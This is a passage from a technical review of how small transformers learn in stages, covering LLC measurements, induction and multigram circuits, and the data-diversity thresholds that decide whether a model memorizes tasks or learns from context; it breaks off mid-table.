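Hoogland and colleagues also trained transformers with about 50,000 parameters on linear regression. Each prompt contained up to eight examples, each made up of four random numbers and their weighted sum plus some noise. The weighting changed from prompt to prompt, so the model had to infer it from the earlier examples.

Over the first 1,000 steps, the model learned to answer close to zero every time, which is the best strategy that ignores the examples. By step 40,000, it had learned to use the examples, and its LLC had risen by another 149. Both boundaries are visible in the loss.

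The next two stages lasted until step 320,000. The loss fell by only 0.12, but the LLC fell by 56. The model got worse at prompts with unusually large inputs, and many weights in its final normalization layer shrank to zero, although the team didn't use weight decay. The model seems to have become simpler by specializing in typical inputs. Someone watching only the loss would have missed this change. Standard measures of the loss's curvature revealed only one of the four stage boundaries in this run.

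This is better evidence for the LLC than the small dip in the language model, because the drop is much larger and comes with visible changes in the weights. But Hoogland and colleagues can't show that those changes explain the whole drop. A weight contributes to the drop only if it has no effect on the model's output, and nobody knows how close to zero it has to be for that.

### Does learning always go from short patterns to long ones?

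The language model learned short patterns before long ones. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports a similar order, in which models learn single-word frequencies first and five-word sequences later. In *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026), transformers trained on an artificial language also began by learning pairs and triples of tokens, using only their first layers. They gradually began to use deeper layers as they learned the language's hierarchical structure.

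*Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) found the opposite order on another artificial grammar. The most general categories of token appeared early in training, and the most local ones were complete only at step 134,000. But the experiment measured when the tokens' embeddings formed clusters, not what the model predicted. A model could learn to predict local patterns before its embeddings cluster by local category, so the results may not conflict.

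Whether a model learns in separate stages can depend on the data. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) trained transformers on random artificial languages in which up to three earlier tokens determine the odds of the next one. With one type of grammar, the models first learned to use only the latest token and later learned to use all three. Doubling the vocabulary made the first stage take twice as long and the second about eight times as long. With another type of grammar, there was only one stage, and doubling the vocabulary made it about 40% longer.

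### How similar heads become specialized

The LLC of a whole model shows that something changed, but not where. Wang and colleagues therefore refined it in two ways. In the weight-refined version, only one part of the model, such as a single attention head, varies while the other weights stay fixed. In the data-refined version, the researcher measures the loss on a chosen type of text, such as computer code. Researchers can combine the two to estimate how much a head has learned about code.

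They applied these measurements to the same two-layer, 16-head model. By the end of training, two heads attended to the previous token, one attended to the current token and two were induction heads. Ablating any of the other eleven mainly hurt the prediction of multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens that may have gaps, such as "Chamber of Commerce" or "prevent … from".

The heads' LLC curves looked alike at first but later diverged. A clustering program given only these curves sorted the heads into groups that matched these types. This is modest evidence, because each layer had only eight heads and the number of groups was chosen by eye, though the groups also mostly fitted three other seeds. In the second layer, the heads that had memorized the most multigrams had the highest LLCs, while heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction or closing brackets, had lower ones.

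The two induction heads had almost the same LLC on ordinary training text, but one had a much higher value on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialized in patterns common in code. When they ablated it, the model's predictions did worsen most on repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. This head also formed several thousand steps after the other one.

Some heads changed function during training. The two heads that became previous-token heads first handled common phrases. At step 8,500, a first-layer head helped to predict "ago" in phrases such as "years ago", but by the end of training a second-layer head did this instead. A researcher who labeled the heads only at the end of training would have missed both changes.

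### The multigram circuit

A single head can handle a simple multigram, but a more complex multigram may need heads in both layers. Wang and colleagues suspected that such cooperation would replace some of what the heads had learned earlier. To test this, they estimated how much each head had learned about simple multigrams by measuring its LLC on the predictions of a trained one-layer model, which can't combine heads across layers.

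From about the third stage, this estimate fell relative to the ordinary one in every head. It fell especially far in the first-layer multigram heads, which was surprising because ablations suggested that these heads still mainly handled multigrams. Wang and colleagues concluded that the heads were forgetting some simple phrases and starting to pass information to the second layer. They call the resulting set of connected heads the multigram circuit.

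Wang and colleagues directly tested one connection, from the first-layer multigram heads to a second-layer head that closes brackets. In "(a (b) c", the first bracket is still open although the second has closed, so finding the latest opening bracket isn't enough. They replaced the multigram heads' output with its average, but only in the input to the bracket head. This raised the loss on nested brackets, starting at about the point in training when they expected the heads to begin working together. By the end of training, it had only a small effect on brackets that weren't nested.

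So the bracket head came to depend on the first layer for the harder cases. The evidence for the rest of the circuit is less direct and comes mainly from composition scores, which use the weights to estimate how much one head reads from another. These scores rose together across the multigram heads in the fourth stage. The circuit may also help explain the dip in the whole model's LLC, because the multigram heads' LLCs began to fall after the second stage in every seed, including seeds in which the whole model's LLC did not dip.

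### The embryology of a language model

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) tried another way of finding structure without knowing it in advance. They returned to the same two-layer model and described each token in its context by 16 numbers, one per head. Each number is a susceptibility, which here estimates how the head would respond if that token became slightly more common in that context. They then used a program called UMAP to plot the tokens as points, placing those with similar sets of numbers close together.

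The points form a long, thin shape that the team nicknamed the rainbow serpent. It stretches from tokens that most heads make more likely to tokens that most heads make less likely. Its long direction accounts for 99% of the variation at step 900 and 95% at the end of training. The researchers colored the points by type, such as numbers, word endings and induction patterns. The colors are mixed at step 900 and still largely mixed at step 9,000, but by step 17,500 they form bands. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the serpent also thickens as the induction patterns move to one side, which is consistent with when the induction circuit forms.

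The plots also revealed a new structure, which the team calls the spacing fin. By step 9,000, a group of spaces, line breaks and similar tokens had separated from the main body, and it later rejoined the body as the fin. These tokens all follow other spacing tokens, and those further out along the fin tend to follow longer runs of spaces. This suggests that the model tells these tokens apart by counting the spaces before them, possibly using many heads together.

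Nobody has yet found the mechanism or shown by ablation that the model counts. One place to look is a first-layer head that, in the 2024 study of single heads, spread its attention over all the earlier single spaces at step 8,500. The fin may also be large because the tokenizer produces many separate spaces. UMAP can distort distances, but the group stayed separate at step 9,000 when the team changed UMAP's main setting.

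The team repeated the analysis on three more seeds. Different heads did the same jobs in different seeds, but the types of token ended up in similar places and the shape developed in a similar way. All four runs used the same architecture and the same kind of data, so it isn't clear whether a different model would develop the same shape.

### Does a smooth loss curve hide many small jumps?

Nanda guesses that a smooth loss curve averages over many small jumps. This means both that the model goes through many separate changes that are not visible in the loss, and that each change is sudden.

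The evidence for the first claim is good. In the two-layer model, the loss fell at a steady rate while different abilities developed. Two heads formed thousands of steps apart during what looked like one induction transition. Changing the test data also makes hidden stages easier to see. The induction stage stands out on code, and comparing the model with a one-layer model makes the multigram stage clearer. In a companion post, *stagewise development in neural networks*, Hoogland's team suggests a model may pause in learning one part of the data while it keeps improving on the rest.

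The second claim has weaker support. The fourth stage lasted 8,500 steps, as long as all the training before it, and the induction circuit began to form much earlier. Composition scores between the circuit's heads rose gradually from around step 2,000, though the rate changed at about step 8,500. Susceptibilities for induction patterns also began to rise slowly around step 2,000 and sped up only shortly before step 10,000. The heads' attention to the right tokens, however, changed mostly in the fourth stage. As with modular addition, whether the change looks sudden depends on the measurement.

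A smooth loss curve is compatible with a model learning each pattern either suddenly or gradually. If a model learns 1,000 patterns instantly but at different times, the average loss falls smoothly, and it can follow exactly the same curve if the model learns each pattern slowly. Telling these cases apart would require tracking the loss on many individual patterns, with checkpoints close enough together to catch a jump. Hoogland and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 10 steps, so their run would allow such a test.

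If circuits build up gradually before they affect behavior, researchers should be able to detect them early. Howe forecast induction this way, but he had to know which heads to watch. Measuring the LLC doesn't require knowing the circuit, but so far researchers have mostly used it after training, to match its changes to known events. According to Barez and colleagues, nobody has yet used it to predict a transition.

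## How the number of training tasks decides between memorizing and generalizing

The LLC can show that a model has changed, but not which algorithm it changed to. On a synthetic task, researchers can write down the algorithms a model might learn, calculate what each would predict, and see which predictions the model matches at each checkpoint. Several teams have used this method to study data diversity, the number of distinct tasks in the training data.

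In modular addition, models generalized when they had many training pairs and memorized the pairs when they had few. Something similar happens when every training sequence comes from one of a fixed set of tasks. The model can store the tasks in its weights and recognize which one produced the current sequence, or it can learn a general method that works out any task from the sequence alone. Storing the tasks gives a lower training loss in most of these experiments, but models trained on enough tasks still learn the general method.

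### A threshold in regression

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) trained transformers on much the same regression problem that Hoogland and colleagues later used, with up to 16 examples per prompt and eight random numbers per example. A task is one set of eight weights for summing those numbers. The team drew M tasks before training and trained only on those, with fresh examples every time.

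They compared the models with two ideal estimators. One knows the M tasks and averages their coefficients, giving each task a weight proportional to

exp(−E/2σ²)

where E is the task's total squared error on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise, here 0.25. If one task's total error is higher than another's by 2, it gets about a fifty-fifth of the weight. The other estimator, ridge regression, ignores the stored tasks. It finds the coefficients that minimize the squared error plus σ² times the sum of the squared coefficients. This is the best method for new tasks drawn from the same distribution.

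The main model had 8 layers and a width of 128. When trained on up to about 64 tasks, it matched the estimator that is given the training tasks, and it did badly on new ones. When trained on more tasks, it did better on new ones than that estimator. More training moved the model toward that estimator when there were fewer than 16,384 tasks, and toward ridge regression when there were more than 32,768. For a model with half the depth and width, this threshold lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

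The result above the threshold is surprising because ridge regression has a higher training loss than memorizing the training tasks, so more training should have moved the model away from it. Imprecise memory of those tasks doesn't explain the result. Raventós and colleagues tested a predictor that replaces each memorized task with a range of similar ones, and they chose the width of that range to work best on new tasks, but the transformer still did better.

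They also looked for signs that the smaller model would have switched to the stored tasks with more training. When trained on few tasks, it approached ridge regression and then moved away. The step at which it came closest grew as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so doubling M delayed this turning point by about 39%. With more than 1,024 tasks, the model did not turn away within 2 million steps, although the trend predicted that it would. But the learning rate was falling toward the end of these runs, so a slow return to the stored tasks would have been hard to see.

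### Four ways to predict a Markov chain

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) used a task based on Markov chains, which allows four strategies where regression allowed two. A Markov chain moves at random among a fixed set of states, and the odds of the next state depend only on the current one. A table of these odds, with one row for each current state and one column for each next state, defines the chain. The experimenter draws K chains at random before training. Every training sequence comes from one of them, and the model has to predict each next state.

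The model can count what has happened in the sequence so far, or it can look up which stored chain probably produced the sequence. In either case it can use single states or pairs of neighboring states. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and two stored chains. One chain switches state with probability 0.9 at each step, and the other stays where it is with probability 0.9. After the sequence ABABA, the four strategies give these chances that B comes next:

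| Strategy | Reasoning | Chance of B |
|---|---|---|
| Single-state counting | B makes up 2 of the 5 states | 0.4 |
| Pair counting | B followed A both times | 1 |
| Single-state lookup | Both chains spend half their time in B, so either could have produced the sequence: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Pair lookup | Four switches have probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 under one chain and 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 under the other, so it is almost certainly the switching chain | About 0.9 |

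Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, add one imaginary observation of each outcome to the counts, so that a short sequence never gives a probability of 0 or 1. This changes an estimate of 0.4 to 3/7 (about 0.43) and an estimate of 1 to 3/4.

Pair lookup works only on stored chains, but it needs less evidence than pair counting, which works on any chain. With ten states, a sequence of 256 states contains only about 25 transitions out of each state, and pair counting has to estimate ten probabilities from them. Pair lookup only has to identify which stored chain produced the sequence, and then it has the exact probabilities. Gibson and colleagues calculated that with 128 chains, pair lookup approaches its best performance after about 100 states, while pair counting needs about 10,000 to perform comparably.

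Park and colleagues used three tests to identify a model's strategy. First, they shuffled the sequence, which preserves the single-state counts but destroys the pairs, so a large change in the predictions shows that the model uses pairs. Second, they gave the model sequences from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of unfamiliar chains, which would indicate lookup. Third, they searched for the weighted average of the four ideal predictors that best matched the model's output. The match was almost exact in every setting, and weights fitted only on training chains also predicted how well the model did on new chains.

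With 64 chains, most of the weight moved from single-state counting to pair counting. After about 1,000 steps, it began moving slowly to pair lookup, and performance on new chains got worse. In a run with 128 chains, the model changed strategy while its error on the training chains fell smoothly.

The number of chains needed for the model to count pairs instead of using lookup depended on how easily it could store the chains. A model four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before pair counting appeared. When the chains had two states instead of ten, pair counting almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains. Two-state chains are easier to store because each has only 2 independent probabilities, compared with 90 for a ten-state chain.

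### The phases over training

Gibson and colleagues repeated the experiment with two-layer transformers of width 64, using chains with ten states and sequences of up to 256 states. They trained models on 8 to 1,024 chains for a million steps. At each checkpoint, they measured the extra loss the model's probabilities would incur if a given ideal predictor's probabilities were the true ones. They averaged this over training chains and new chains, because two strategies can agree on one group and differ on the other.

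Almost every model started with single-state counting. What followed depended on the number of chains:

| Chains in the training data | After single-state counting |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Single-state lookup, then gradually pair lookup |
| About 94 to 7,000 | A sudden change to pair counting, then slowly pair lookup |
| More than about 7,000 (extrapolated) | A sudden change to pair counting, which lasts |

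Plateaus in the training loss are close to the losses of the corresponding ideal predictors. The internal measurements change at the same boundaries. For instance, first-layer attention to the previous state rises sharply when a model starts to use pairs, and the induction pattern in the second layer appears only during pair counting.

### The circuit behind each phase

A model could match an ideal predictor's output while computing it differently, so Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits with edge ablation, which removes a single connection between two parts of a model instead of a whole part. They replaced one part's output with its average, as Wang and colleagues did when testing the bracket head, but only in the input to one later part, and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

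When the team treated the queries, keys and values of each attention layer separately, the model had 23 connections. They kept the ones whose removal had a large effect, cut all the others at once, and then added or removed connections to see whether the circuit needed correcting. This gave a different circuit for each strategy:

| Strategy | First attention layer | First MLP layer | Second attention layer | Second MLP layer |
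|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-state counting | Averages the sequence | Turns the average into logits | Not needed | Not needed |
| Single-state lookup | Averages the sequence | Combines the average with the current state | Minor role | Retrieves the stored odds |
| Pair counting | Copies the previous state | Encodes each pair | Averages what followed earlier occurrences of the current state | Turns the result into logits |
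| Pair lookup | Copies the previous state | Encodes each pair | Averages all the pairs | Retrieves the stored odds |

The pair-counting circuit is an induction head that averages over all earlier matches, so it outputs frequencies instead of copying one token. Like an ordinary induction head, both pair strategies need two attention layers, one to attach the previous state and another to gather the resulting pairs. In the experiments, a one-layer model never went beyond the two single-state strategies.

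Pair lookup also needs the first MLP layer. Suppose the model represented each pair as the sum of a vector for the previous state and a vector for the current state, then averaged these sums. ABABA and AABBA would give the same average, because in both sequences A and B each come first in two pairs and second in two pairs. Yet ABABA has four switches, while AABBA has two switches and two stays. The MLP layer avoids this problem by giving each pair a vector that isn't just such a sum.

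The team calls the average of the encoded pairs a task vector because it identifies the chain. To test this, they took the task vector from a sequence produced by one chain and inserted it while the model read a sequence from another. The model then predicted according to the first chain. Linear decoders also recovered the chain's identity from the task vector better than they recovered the pair frequencies, which suggests that the model was recognizing chains rather than counting pairs.

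The evidence is weaker for models that generalize first and memorize later. With 64 and 128 chains, the few connections in the proposed pair-lookup circuit weren't enough to recover the model's performance, and many more were needed. Swapping the task vectors still worked, so the main idea probably holds, but the full circuit in these models must be more complicated.

### The first threshold is a race

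Gibson and colleagues argue that the boundary at 94 chains depends on which circuit develops first. The pair-counting circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while lookup takes longer as the number grows. A lack of room to store chains can't explain the boundary, because models trained on several hundred chains eventually memorize many of them.

The circuit that develops first also slows down the other. Suppose the model gives the correct next state the probability

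θp + (1 − θ)q

where p is the probability from pair counting, q is the probability from lookup, and θ sets how much the model relies on pair counting. Gradient descent raises θ whenever p is larger than q. The gradient that improves pair counting is proportional to θ, and the one that improves lookup is proportional to 1 − θ. Once θ reaches 0.9, these factors are 0.9 and 0.1, so lookup improves much more slowly and the early lead grows.

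The idea of a race between memorizing and generalizing comes from Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*. They trained a model with one attention layer and an MLP to label an item. The prompt always contained a labeled copy of the item, so the model could either copy the label or remember it from training. Models memorized when training included far fewer than 10,000 items and copied when it included far more.

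In Nguyen and Reddy's simplified version, the attention layer learns to copy at a speed proportional to the average probability that the MLP still gives to the wrong label. This speed falls to zero if the MLP memorizes every item first, so copying never develops, but if the MLP can't memorize everything, copying always develops eventually. The time this takes depends exponentially on the starting weights, so near the threshold, different seeds should produce models that either copy or memorize, with few in between. Nguyen and Reddy found this split, and so did Gibson and colleagues when they trained models from 64 seeds on 94 chains. Some formed the induction head early, and the others still hadn't formed it after 50,000 steps.

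Gibson and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the speed of each circuit. In one experiment, they cut the gradient for attention to the previous state to a tenth, without changing what the model computed from its weights. This slowed pair counting and roughly doubled the threshold. In another, they gave the second MLP layer the identity of the chain that produced each sequence. This sped up memorization and raised the threshold about tenfold. Slowing the gradient is the better test because it does not change the model's storage capacity, while supplying the chain's identity also reduces how much the model has to learn and store.

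### How pair counting gets started

An induction head would be slow to start forming if its parts were useless without one another, as with the product of small numbers that illustrated Singh and colleagues' plateau. Gibson and colleagues studied this in an attention-only model with a few parameters and found two slight regularities that make each part useful on its own.

The first regularity is that a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to a state after two steps. The next state is therefore slightly more likely to equal the previous one, which rewards attention to the previous state. The second is that if state B often follows state A, the text before B contains slightly more of A. This rewards matching even before the first layer has learned to pick out the previous state. Resampling the second-to-last state removed the first regularity, and attention to the previous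 state then grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it, as the theory predicted.

In this simplified model, formation time grows as N/log N, where N is the sequence length. This is much slower than the N² growth that Muşat and colleagues proved for a prompt with a single match, probably because about a tenth of the positions here match the current state at any sequence length. The rule did not hold with the main transformer's optimizer and position encoding, so it can't predict when that model will start to count pairs.

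### Why generalization can disappear

With between 94 and about 7,000 training chains, the model learns pair counting first, but pair lookup can reach a lower training loss because it needs less of the sequence to make good predictions. The gradient therefore still weakly favors memorizing the chains, and the model gradually switches to pair lookup. During the switch, it gets better on training chains and worse on new ones.

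Memorizing has no such advantage in the label-copying task, because copying and memorizing can both answer every training question. Nguyen and Reddy's model lost its ability to copy only when weight decay was stronger on the attention layer than on the MLP, so two models can lose the same ability for different reasons.

Gibson and colleagues measured how long pair counting lasted, from its sudden appearance until the training loss fell below the best that pair counting can achieve. The part of this time that grows without limit is roughly proportional to

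1/(7,000 − K)²

Going from 1,000 chains to 4,000 halves the distance to 7,000, so this part becomes four times as long. At 6,500 chains, it is 144 times as long as at 1,000. According to this fit, the model never switches above 7,000 chains.

No finite experiment can show that a strategy lasts forever, so the team made a second estimate. They counted a chain as memorized if the model predicted its sequences measurably better than ideal pair counting. With more than about 256 chains, the models were on course to memorize only some of them, and the fraction fell steadily as the number of chains grew. A straight line through these results reaches zero at about 5,000 chains. The two estimates roughly agree, but both rely on extrapolation.

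The team attributes this second threshold to limited capacity. They built a smaller model of the pair-lookup circuit and varied the size of each part. A deeper pair encoder made little difference. But the number of chains at which lookup stopped beating pair counting rose roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector, and it fell about tenfold when they removed one of the decoder's two hidden layers. The main difficulty therefore seems to be turning a task vector into the right probabilities for thousands of chains, rather than telling the chains apart.

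This smaller model also generalized to new chains when it was trained on enough chains and had a task vector of about 100 numbers, one for each possible pair of states. It had no induction head and apparently read the pair frequencies from the task vector. The full transformer could do the same when the team forced its second attention layer to average over the whole sequence. A model that matches the pair-counting predictor therefore does not necessarily have an induction head.

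The threshold in regression is probably more like the one at 7,000 chains than the one at 94, because Raventós and colleagues also looked at whether more training returns the model to the stored tasks. Their results only partly fit the idea that a limit on storage sets the threshold. More depth or width raised the threshold in the smaller model, but more width made no difference in the main one. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also made the models less accurate.

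### Trading loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the same changes without referring to circuits. They treat training as if it were a rational choice between a memorizing strategy and a generalizing one. The choice starts with a preference for the simpler strategy and shifts toward the more accurate one as evidence accumulates. Their formula for the log odds in favor of memorizing is

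γ t^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 · (C_M^β − C_G^β)

Here t is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the memorizing strategy's loss is, and C_M and C_G are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing strategies. The team estimated each strategy's complexity as the compressed size of the code and data it needs. Storing more tasks requires more data, so C_M grows with the number of tasks. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to trained models.

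At first the complexity term dominates, so the formula favors generalizing. The loss term grows with training and can eventually exceed the complexity term. This resembles the free-energy trade-off in singular learning theory. Wurgaft and colleagues note that Carroll and colleagues used that theory in 2025 to explain temporary generalization in regression and arrived at a similar formula.

The log odds also determine a predicted output for each next token. If memorizing has a probability of 0.7, the predicted output is 70% the memorizing strategy's and 30% the generalizing strategy's. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on regression, on a version of Nguyen and Reddy's labeling task, and on a simpler relative of the Markov task in which the model estimates how often each type of ball comes out of an urn. With only three fitted constants for 11 training runs, the formula explained about 97%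 of the variation in the regression models' outputs. It did about as well on the urn task and agreed with the labeling models 92% of the time.

The formula also predicts when generalization will give way to memorization:

t = [ln 2 · (C_M^β − C_G^β) / (γ ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity penalty would make generalization last four times as long. The measured times in the urn task did grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks. Models with wider MLP layers memorized more, and their fitted complexity penalty was lower. The lower penalty describes the effect of width but doesn't explain it, because the team fitted the penalty to the models' behavior.

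Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim that models above the regression threshold only move toward the general method. In their urn experiments, even models trained on many tasks drifted slowly toward memorizing. On this view, the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found is the number of tasks above which the drift is too slow to notice in a training run of ordinary length.

### Which experiments could separate the two accounts

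The two accounts partly agree, and Reddy is an author of both. Both predict that models generalize before they memorize, that generalization lasts longer with more tasks, and that wider models memorize more readily, so Park and colleagues' result on width doesn't help choose between them. The accounts have also been applied to different choices so far. Wurgaft and colleagues modeled two strategies, while the threshold at 94 chains involves a third, single-state lookup, which is a cruder way of memorizing.

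Near a threshold, the accounts make different predictions about individual models. If the odds are even, Wurgaft and colleagues' formula predicts that every model will give a half-and-half mixture of the two outputs. The race account predicts that models trained from some seeds will use one strategy and the rest will use the other. At 94 chains, the models split this way, which favors the race account. The later change from pair counting to pair lookup is gradual within each model, and a weighted mixture describes it well.

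Slowing one circuit's learning doubled the threshold, even though it changed neither the loss nor the complexity of any strategy. A formula based on loss and complexity would predict no change if its constants were held fixed. Refitting the constants might accommodate the result, since they are supposed to reflect how a particular model learns, but then the formula would not have predicted it.

The two accounts disagree most clearly when there are many tasks. Under the capacity account, a model trained on more chains than it can store keeps generalizing however long it trains, and a larger decoder can store more chains. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the time before the model switches to memorizing is infinite only if the two strategies have the same loss, and whether they do depends on the data, not the size of the model. Gibson and colleagues calculate that ideal pair lookup keeps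 its advantage over pair counting across a broad range of K, so the formula would predict that the model eventually switches, but late.

The last two switches that Wurgaft and colleagues measured came later than predicted, which may indicate a capacity limit. They attribute the delay to the learning-rate schedule, but limited capacity would also delay the switches. A better test would use narrow transformers, whose storage limit should be low enough to exceed with little compute. The researcher would fit the formula to runs with few chains, use it to predict when the switch would occur with a number of chains well above the limit, and train at a constant learning rate for several times the predicted duration. If the model still counted pairs at the end, and a wider model trained on the same chains had switched, capacity would be the better explanation.

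## How frequency and repetition in the data decide what is stored in the weights

In the experiments on data diversity, every training task was about equally common. But in ordinary text, some facts recur in thousands of documents, while a minor character's name may appear ten times in one story and nowhere else. These differences in frequency and repetition also affect whether a model stores answers in its weights or gets them from the prompt.

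Suppose a prompt contains "Marta's dog is called Bruno" and ends with "Marta's dog is called". The model has never seen this dog's name in training, so it has to get the answer from the prompt, which is in-context learning. If the whole prompt is "The capital of France is", the model has to recall the answer from training, which is in-weights learning. Often either would work. For example, when an article names the capital of France twice, the model can predict the second mention by copying the first or by recalling the name from training.

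### Bursts, rare classes and skewed frequencies

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) built a task with this ambiguity from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. A prompt shows eight drawings, each followed by its label, then a ninth drawing (the query) that the model has to label. Each character, or class, normally keeps the same label throughout training.

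In a "bursty" prompt, three of the eight drawings show the query's character, so the model can copy the label. Another three all show one other character, so the model can't just choose the most frequent label. In the remaining prompts, the characters are random and the query's character is usually missing, so the model has to recall that character's label.

The team tested in-context learning with two characters that the model had never seen, which they labeled 0 and 1 at random in each prompt. They tested in-weights learning with familiar characters and their usual labels, but left the query's character out of the examples.

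A higher share of bursty prompts improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the drawings, had the same effect. Each character appears less often in training when there are more of them, but that doesn't fully explain the effect. At the same number of exposures per character, the model trained on 1,600 characters was still much slower to memorize their labels.

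Giving each character several possible labels, with only one used within a prompt, also strengthened in-context learning. More surprisingly, using 20 different drawings of each character instead of one strengthened it too. Varied drawings make both in-context learning and memorization harder, but they apparently hurt memorization more.

In these experiments, a gain in one ability came with a loss in the other, except when character frequencies were skewed. Chan and colleagues used 12,800 characters and made the character of rank x appear with probability proportional to 1/x^α, a Zipfian distribution. With α = 0, all characters are equally common, and the model learned only to use the prompt. With α = 1, the ten most common characters account for about 29% of draws, and about nine in ten characters are rarer than they would be with equal frequencies. The model then memorized the ten most common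 characters and still used the prompt for new ones. With a larger α, in-context learning disappeared. At α = 2, the ten most common characters account for 94% of draws. The model didn't memorize the rarer characters at any setting.

Word frequencies in natural languages follow a Zipfian distribution with α close to 1, which may help explain why language models can both learn from context and store information in their weights. But Chan and colleagues warn that the best value of α may depend on the training set-up. The right data also isn't enough without a suitable architecture, since recurrent networks the same size as the transformers never did better than chance on the in-context test.

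### A race between copying and memorizing

Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, reproduced most of these effects in a much simpler model. Reddy replaced the drawings with random vectors with some added noise, and shared 32 labels among all the classes. The network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small MLP that chose the label.

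Reddy suggests that the network learns to copy and to memorize independently, at different speeds, until the loss is close to zero. More classes and noisier items slow memorization, while more examples of the query's class speed up copying. With α = 1, the network quickly memorizes the common classes, but the many rare ones still cause enough loss to make it learn to copy. Once it can copy, the loss is nearly zero everywhere and memorization stops. With a larger α, the rare classes appear too seldom to make the network learn to copy.

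When Reddy mixed in prompts that only copying could solve and others that only memory could solve, the network learned both abilities. A lack of capacity therefore can't explain why it otherwise learned only one, which supports the idea of a race.

Copying appeared abruptly, when an induction head formed. To explain this, Reddy reduced the network to three numbers. The number p sets how strongly each label attends to the item before it, q sets how strongly the query looks for a matching item, and r sets how strongly the output depends on the labels that the query attends to. With n labels in the prompt and m labels in total, the loss is

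loss = ln[1 + (n − 1)e^(−u) + (m − n)e^(−v)]

where

u = r(e^s − 1)/(e^s + 2n)
v = r e^s/(e^s + 2n)
s = q e^p/(e^p + n)

Here u is the right label's lead over the other labels in the prompt, v is its lead over labels that aren't in the prompt, and s is the extra attention score that the right label gets.

All three numbers start at zero. With n = 8 and m = 32, the initial loss is ln 32 ≈ 3.47, which is the loss from guessing uniformly among all the labels. At that point only r has a nonzero gradient. As r grows, the model gives less probability to labels that aren't in the prompt, and the loss slowly approaches ln 8 ≈ 2.08. The gradient of q is proportional to r, and the gradient of p is zero until both r and q have grown. Once r is large enough, q and p grow quickly and the loss drops suddenly.

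This explanation predicts that r has no gradient at the start if every label appears in every prompt, because then m = n and there are no labels to rule out. Reddy tested this in a simplified network with eight labels, and only two of six seeds learned to copy. The full network also became unreliable. So learning to guess among the labels in the prompt seems to help the induction head form, even though guessing isn't part of the finished circuit.

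The simplified network always ended up memorizing when some of the training prompts weren't bursty, whereas Chan and colleagues' models learned to use the prompt even when 10% weren't. This may be because Chan and colleagues stopped training too early to see the final result.

### In-context learning can fade

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) extended the Omniglot experiments from 500,000 steps to as many as 50 million. Every prompt was bursty, so copying was always enough to solve the task. In-context learning still peaked and then faded, while the training loss kept falling and in-weights learning slowly improved.

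This conflicts with the idea of a simple race, in which learning should stop once one method solves the task. Singh and colleagues suggest that copying never solves it perfectly, because attention puts some weight on the wrong examples and keeps the right label's probability below 1. Even at a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.01, which leaves a small gradient toward any more exact method. Over millions of steps, that could be enough to replace copying. In-context learning didn't fade in Reddy's simulations, perhaps because his network was much smaller.

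The data affected how fast in-context learning faded. With more characters, it reached a higher peak and declined more slowly. More drawings per character also raised the peak at first, but made the decline steeper. When two datasets each had 256,000 drawings, in-context learning was stronger and lasted longer with 12,800 characters (20 drawings of each) than with 1,600 characters (160 drawings of each). A Zipfian distribution with α = 1 greatly delayed the peak and made the decline gentle. In-context learning also rose and fell when the team replaced the drawings with token embeddings from LLaMA, a family of language models, though they didn't train language models themselves.

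Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, prevented the fading throughout training unless it was too strong. Fading is the reverse of grokking, but weight decay favors the general solution in both cases. Applying it only to the MLP layers or the image encoder also helped, while applying it only to the attention layers didn't. This fits Nguyen and Reddy's finding that their model lost its ability to copy when weight decay was stronger on attention than on the MLP.

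In-context learning also lasted longer in wider models. To find out why, the team trained models on tasks that required only memorization or only copying. Extra width consistently helped memorization but not copying, so the team concluded that width made copying last longer by reducing competition for space in the residual stream.

### The strategy that replaces it

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the fading of in-context learning in a model small enough to analyze in detail. The model had two attention layers with eight heads each, a width of 64 and no MLP layers. It learned 12,800 characters from prompts with two labeled examples each.

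The strategy that replaced in-context learning turned out to be a mixture, which the team calls context-constrained in-weights learning. The model remembers which label belongs to the query, but it can give that label only if it appears somewhere in the prompt. Suppose characters X, Y and Z have the labels 24, 25 and 26 throughout training. The team's test prompts then separate the possible strategies:

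| Examples in the prompt, with X as the query | In-context learning | Pure in-weights learning | Context-constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is 24, Y is 25 (as in training) | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| X is 0, Y is 1 | 0 | 24 | Guess |
| Y is 25, Z is 26 | Guess | 24 | Guess |
| Y is 24, Z is 26 | Guess | 24 | 24 |
| X is 25, Y is 24 | 25 | 24 | 24 |

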